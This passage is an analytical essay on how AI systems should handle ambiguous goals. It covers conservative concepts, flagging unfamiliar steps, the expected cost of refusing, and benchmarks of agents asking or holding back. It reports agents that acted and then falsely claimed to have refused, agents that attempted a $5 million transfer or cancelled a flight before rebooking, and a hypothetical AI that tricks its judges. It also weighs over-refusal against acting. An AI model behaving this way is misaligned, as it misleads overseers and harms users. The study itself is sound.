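They are still relevant when the difficulty is purely factual. If a debate convinces the mayor that the bacterium would starve the fish, and she has always cared about the fish, she can say which goal she meant. Better factual judgments should then lead to better answers about goals. The inference is less secure if she has never considered whether she cares about the outcome. Suppose the bacterium would leave the fish alone but replace the lake's natural microbes with artificial ones. A helper that explains this to her may also influence her opinion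 of it, and no one could check her reply against a known correct answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closest to this situation, because it uses subjective questions to which neither the debaters nor the judge has a correct answer. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued in line with their own beliefs. If two copies of one model debate a question about values, the mayor may therefore hear a more persuasive case for the answer the model already favours. The study can't show whether such an answer is less accurate, because it has no correct answers to compare it with.

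A direct experiment could use people's later judgments as a standard. Researchers would ask participants what they wanted from an unfamiliar technology and give them either a debate, a single adviser or no help. They would then teach everyone about the technology for several weeks and ask again. The most useful help would be the kind that brought participants' early answers closest to their later ones. But the teaching could change what people want, so researchers would have to use several independent teachers and check whether their students reached similar conclusions. The experiment would be possible only with technologies that someone already understands well enough to teach.

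## What should a system do when no one can answer?

Sometimes a system's goal hypotheses disagree about a plan that neither its user nor any expert can judge, even with the best help available. The system still has to choose what to do, and each option has a drawback.

| Response | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with familiar means and results | Strange solutions that nobody thought to forbid | New solutions, good ones included |
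| Refuse or wait | Mistakes that people can't undo | Lost benefits, and influence lost to less careful rivals |
| Ask before the option exists | Ambiguities that people can describe in advance | Time spent on hypothetical questions |
| Predict what people would say if they knew more | Wrong answers that come from ignorance | People's chance to answer for themselves |

### Ordinary burritos

Arbital explains conservative concepts with the example of someone who wants a burrito that is safe to eat, and who shows a system five burritos and five other things. A system that learns the simplest rule separating the two groups might accept a burrito that contains botulinum toxin, because none of the rejected examples was poisoned. The person could add a burrito with botulinum to the rejected examples, but the system might still accept one with ricin. If they added that as well, it might still accept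 one with radioactive iodine.

A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that covers the approved examples and admits as few other cases as possible. It can exclude all three poisons without anyone mentioning them, because none of the five approved burritos contained any, just as "prime numbers between 3 and 19" excludes 9⁹⁹⁹. Keeping the rule simple prevents the system from accepting only those five exact arrangements of molecules and never making a sixth burrito. The rule also has to describe the burritos themselves, because a poisoned one can look the same in a photograph.

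A penalty for wrongly accepting something applies only to the mistakes a classifier makes in training. If no training example contains ricin, the classifier can still accept ricin, however large the penalty. This limits a commenter's suggestion on the page that an ordinary classifier might be enough if its designers penalised wrong acceptances 100 times as heavily as wrong rejections.

*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, the system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, instead of building tiny machines to assemble it. This could limit the damage if another safety rule failed. Arbital describes a hypothetical system whose rule against large side effects has a loophole that lets it turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars. A conservative planner would not automatically carry out such a plan, because no plan people have approved includes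 anything like "take stars apart for more paint".

Familiar methods can still be harmful. In the smiles example, Arbital says that a conservative planner might avoid inventing new drugs but still give people existing ones such as heroin. Such a planner would also be of little use to someone with a disease that no existing drug can cure.

Christiano (2016) proposed a different way to get ordinary burritos. The system would assign probabilities to the possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to count as one. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to "a wrapped filling", 30% to "a wrapped filling that is safe to eat" and 10% to "a safe wrapped filling made from kitchen ingredients". A poisoned burrito then has a 60% chance of counting, a safe one built by tiny machines from unusual molecules has a 90% chance, and a normal one is certain to count. The system therefore makes the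 normal one without a separate rule about caution.

Yudkowsky replied that this might still lead to extremes. If the rejected examples were stale, the system might push freshness far beyond anything found in a kitchen. Or it might learn to model the people who judge burritos and make a strange object whose appearance tricks them into feeling certain. He acknowledged that a system with enough imagination to consider many hypotheses might behave conservatively anyway.

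### Flagging the strange steps

A strict conservative rule would block some good plans, so Arbital describes a more flexible version. If an unfamiliar method seems better in other important ways, the system can flag the unfamiliar step and ask the user to check it. For example, the system might find that a tiny machine would make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could.

This sends people the questions they are least able to answer. Suppose 95 steps of a 100-step plan are familiar and five are unlike anything people have approved before. The user could check most of the 95, but the system asks only about the five. Some of those may be easy to judge, such as using a known machine in a new setting. But as steps become less like anything in human experience, the system is more likely to flag them, and they are less likely to be in the comprehensible set, U.

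Flagging still warns the user that the plan contains a strange step, and they can refuse the plan. But they must decide without understanding the step.

The checker could also be a machine. Christiano (2016) argued that a judge of burritos might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system that makes them. If it examined 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each as the maker did, and the total computing power would rise by only half. Training against such a judge would already push a system to make things that were definitely burritos, so Christiano saw little need for separate work on conservative concepts. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that nobody could tamper with and that knew about every poison. Christiano agreed that asking the judge for a verdict wouldn't be enough, and said that finding a strategy that lets the judge win was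 probably the biggest open problem in his approach.

A system that refuses every unfamiliar step doesn't need a checker, but its safety then depends on how "unfamiliar" is defined. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts a dangerous plan once in every million plans considered. A system that considers ten plans will almost certainly not come across such a plan, but one that considers ten million will find about ten on average. It will choose one of them if that plan scores highest on the system's other objectives. The plan might consist entirely of ordinary steps, such as buying flour, repeated until the region has none left.

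Arbital suggests that the definition could treat a plan as unfamiliar if it is the only conservative plan with some special property the search is looking for. But every plan the system chooses is special in at least one way, because the system chose it.

### The price of refusing

In the lake example, suppose that releasing the mirror-image bacterium would be worth 10 units to the town if it turned out to be what the mayor wanted, and would do 50 units of harm if it didn't. The system puts the chance of harm at 10%. The expected value of releasing it is

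0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

Refusing is worth zero, so a system that refused every plan like this would lose 4 units each time on average. More generally, if a plan has benefit B, harm L and a probability p of being the wrong one, acting beats refusing when

p < B / (B + L).

For a harm of 50, this threshold is about 17%. For a harm of 500, it falls to about 2%, and the system should refuse.

Waiting is often better than either option. Suppose that someone might learn enough in a year to answer the question, and that a year of pollution reduces the benefit from 10 to 8.

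| Choice | If the harm is 50 | If the harm is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | −41 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year and get the answer | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Wait a year and get no answer | 2.2 (then act) | 0 (then refuse) |

With the smaller harm, waiting is better than acting immediately only if the chance of getting an answer is above 36%. A system that maximises expected value asks because an answer would be useful. If it expects that no one will ever be able to answer, it has no reason to wait and will act immediately on its best guess.

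Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a similar problem with an AI programmed to optimise human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't quite sure what that colour is, so it uses its best guess. MIRI made the original argument in reply to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, whose approach to safety it thought would not work.

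The paperclip AI is uncertain about the colour but not about whether people want paperclips at all. The 10% in the lake example could be wrong for the same reason, since the system calculates it from its own list of hypotheses. If the true chance of harm were 20%, releasing the bacterium would be worth 0.2 × −50 + 0.8 × 10 = −2, but the system would calculate its value as 4. Designers could instead require the system to refuse any irreversible plan outside U, whatever value it calculates, but this would rule out some plans that would have turned out well.

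A system also has to refuse early enough. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an AI agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several leading models cancelled the flight first, then found they couldn't make the new booking and stopped, leaving the traveller without a flight.

### Rivals that don't wait

A cautious system may have competitors that aren't cautious. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that if delegating to AI is far more efficient than any other way to get things done, it isn't clear that people have a good way to opt out. Opting out together could be a very hard coordination problem.

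Competition doesn't make every risky plan worth taking. Suppose the harm from the bacterium is 500, and there is a 20% chance that a neighbouring town on the same lake will release it during the year the mayor waits. If she would otherwise get her answer, waiting is worth

0.8 × 7.2 − 0.2 × 41 = −2.4.

Refusing is worse with the neighbour than without, but still far better than the −41 she would expect from releasing the bacterium herself. That the neighbour might cause the disaster anyway gives her no reason to cause it first.

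The objection is stronger when acting brings lasting influence. If one company's AI refuses whatever it can't explain and a rival's doesn't, customers may move to the rival, which then has more money and makes more of the decisions. Refusing may protect people from each unexplained plan and still leave less careful systems in charge of the future. To solve this, a company would need more than its own caution. It would need rules that also bind its rivals, or a form of caution that puts them at so little disadvantage that they adopt it willingly.

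### Asking before the option exists

People can reject molecular faces long before anyone can build them, so a system could ask about such outcomes while they are still hypothetical. It then wouldn't have to interrupt anyone later, when delay may do harm.

There is some evidence about timing within a single task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed important information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it to AI agents at different points in their work. They reasoned that if C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then

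value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

because the agent can't take back what it has already done.

In one group of tasks, the researchers left out part of the goal and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Agents that had the full instructions from the start solved 80% of the tasks, and agents that never got the missing part solved 40%. Agents that got it 10% of the way through solved 78%, and those that got it 30% of the way through solved 50%. By 70% of the way through, getting it no longer helped.

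The results differed for missing data sources. An answer a tenth of the way through the task raised the success rate from 33% to 46%, and one at the halfway point still raised it to 36%. The groups were small, and the goal effect was clearest on this one set of short tasks. The researchers also supplied correct answers, so the study shows how asking late reduces success when somebody knows the answer.

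Asking about goals too early is also a problem. A system that has barely explored its options doesn't know which differences will matter, and may exhaust people's patience with questions about wind patterns, as Soares feared. Early questions work best when they are about features that people can already name and that might matter in many later plans, such as whether a smiling thing has to be a person, or whether the system may change what people want.

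Asking people can't uncover a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Even when people can describe an option, their answer may change. Someone who says at 30 that they would never want an artificial heart may feel differently at 70.

People can answer questions about procedure in advance, even though they can't evaluate a plan that doesn't exist yet. In a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital page about ambiguous inductions, Christiano suggests building systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification. A system could ask, "If I find a plan that no one can judge and no one can undo, should I go ahead?" The answer wouldn't settle which goal people meant, but it would settle what the system should do while the goal was in doubt. The system would still need criteria for what counts as judging or undoing a plan, and those words could also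 be ambiguous in unusual cases.

### Predicting the answer

In the same comment, Christiano argued that a capable system could predict a person's answer, so what matters is whether it is motivated to use the prediction. The reply on the Arbital page was that this is circular if the system is still learning what a "user" is. If all its examples come from an office where each worker uses their own computer, "user" could mean the person at the keyboard or the account's owner. When an intruder sits down at somebody's desk, the system can't settle which meaning is right by predicting what the user would say, because it doesn't know whose answer to predict.

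The designers could break this circle by giving the system a list of account owners. The circle is therefore a serious problem for a system that must learn everything from examples, but less serious when designers can define a few basic terms by hand.

Even a perfect prediction of what people would say isn't enough for cases outside U. If the mayor would wrongly approve the bacterium, the system would correctly predict her approval and release it. The system has to predict what she would say if she were better informed, and that depends on how she becomes informed. She might reject the bacterium after a month with a biologist who studies the lake, but accept it after a month with the doctors who treat people made ill by the pollutant, even if they all told her only true things. If every reasonable way of informing her led to the same answer, the system would have good grounds to rely on it.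 Otherwise, there would be no single informed answer to predict.

Extensive learning and very different experiences may also change the values of the person whose wishes the system is trying to predict, and the original person might not accept the new answer as their own. In an essay on extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, Yudkowsky writes that the easiest part of the problem to explain is what we want. He compares it to explaining why you want to fly to London, as opposed to explaining a Boeing 747.

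In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) raise a different concern, that a language model given a term with several legitimate meanings can settle on one and bypass the discussion through which people would normally decide. They call this "ambiguity collapse". In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depicted "sex acts", instead of having people review each book. One danger is that a model replaces the user's reasons with its own standards and presents the result as neutral. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity collapse causes harm.

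A system that predicts informed answers could do the same thing on a much larger scale. To limit the danger, it could use predictions to reject plans but never to approve them. If the system predicts that an informed mayor would say no, it drops the plan, and if it predicts yes, it treats the question as still open. A wrong prediction could then make the system drop a good plan, but it couldn't by itself cause a disaster.

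### Do current systems ask or hold back?

All these responses require a system to notice its uncertainty and change what it does. Researchers have tested this mostly with everyday tasks, where a person can easily supply the missing information or understand the reason to stop.

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 AI models on 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another AI model scored the replies, taking off points for failing to ask good clarifying questions. The average score was 12.8%, and 12 models scored below 10%. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

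In a second set of requests, the user asked the models to make an important personal decision, such as whether to quit a job, and said they would act on the reply. The average score for leaving the decision to the user was 38.7%. The models typically expressed some hesitation but then recommended a choice.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives some support to Christiano's view that motivation matters more than ability. Su and Cardie tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they were simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers may have come from a habit of answering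 "ambiguous".

Newer agents ask more often, though not reliably. Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user in 300 sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude's came 50% of the way through, too late to get most of the benefit of clarifying a goal.

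*AgentAbstain* also tested whether agents hold back when they should. It used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, and in each pair the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of the tasks where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for an agent acting at random. When the instruction was ambiguous, no model did better than 53.3%.

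Agents were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. In a few cases they acted and then claimed to have refused. In a simulation, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only the lack of money in the account stopped them. Liu and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so later models may do better. But in their tests, improvements at completing tasks didn't reliably carry over to holding back.

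Simply making models ask more questions creates other problems. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares strategies for handling ambiguous questions in conversations with a simulated user. On one set of questions, a strategy that relied heavily on clarification reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the conversations became more than twice as long, the model often repeated itself or asked about something irrelevant, and its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. A more selective strategy reduced wrong assumptions only to 0.68 per conversation but raised accuracy slightly, to 64.7%.
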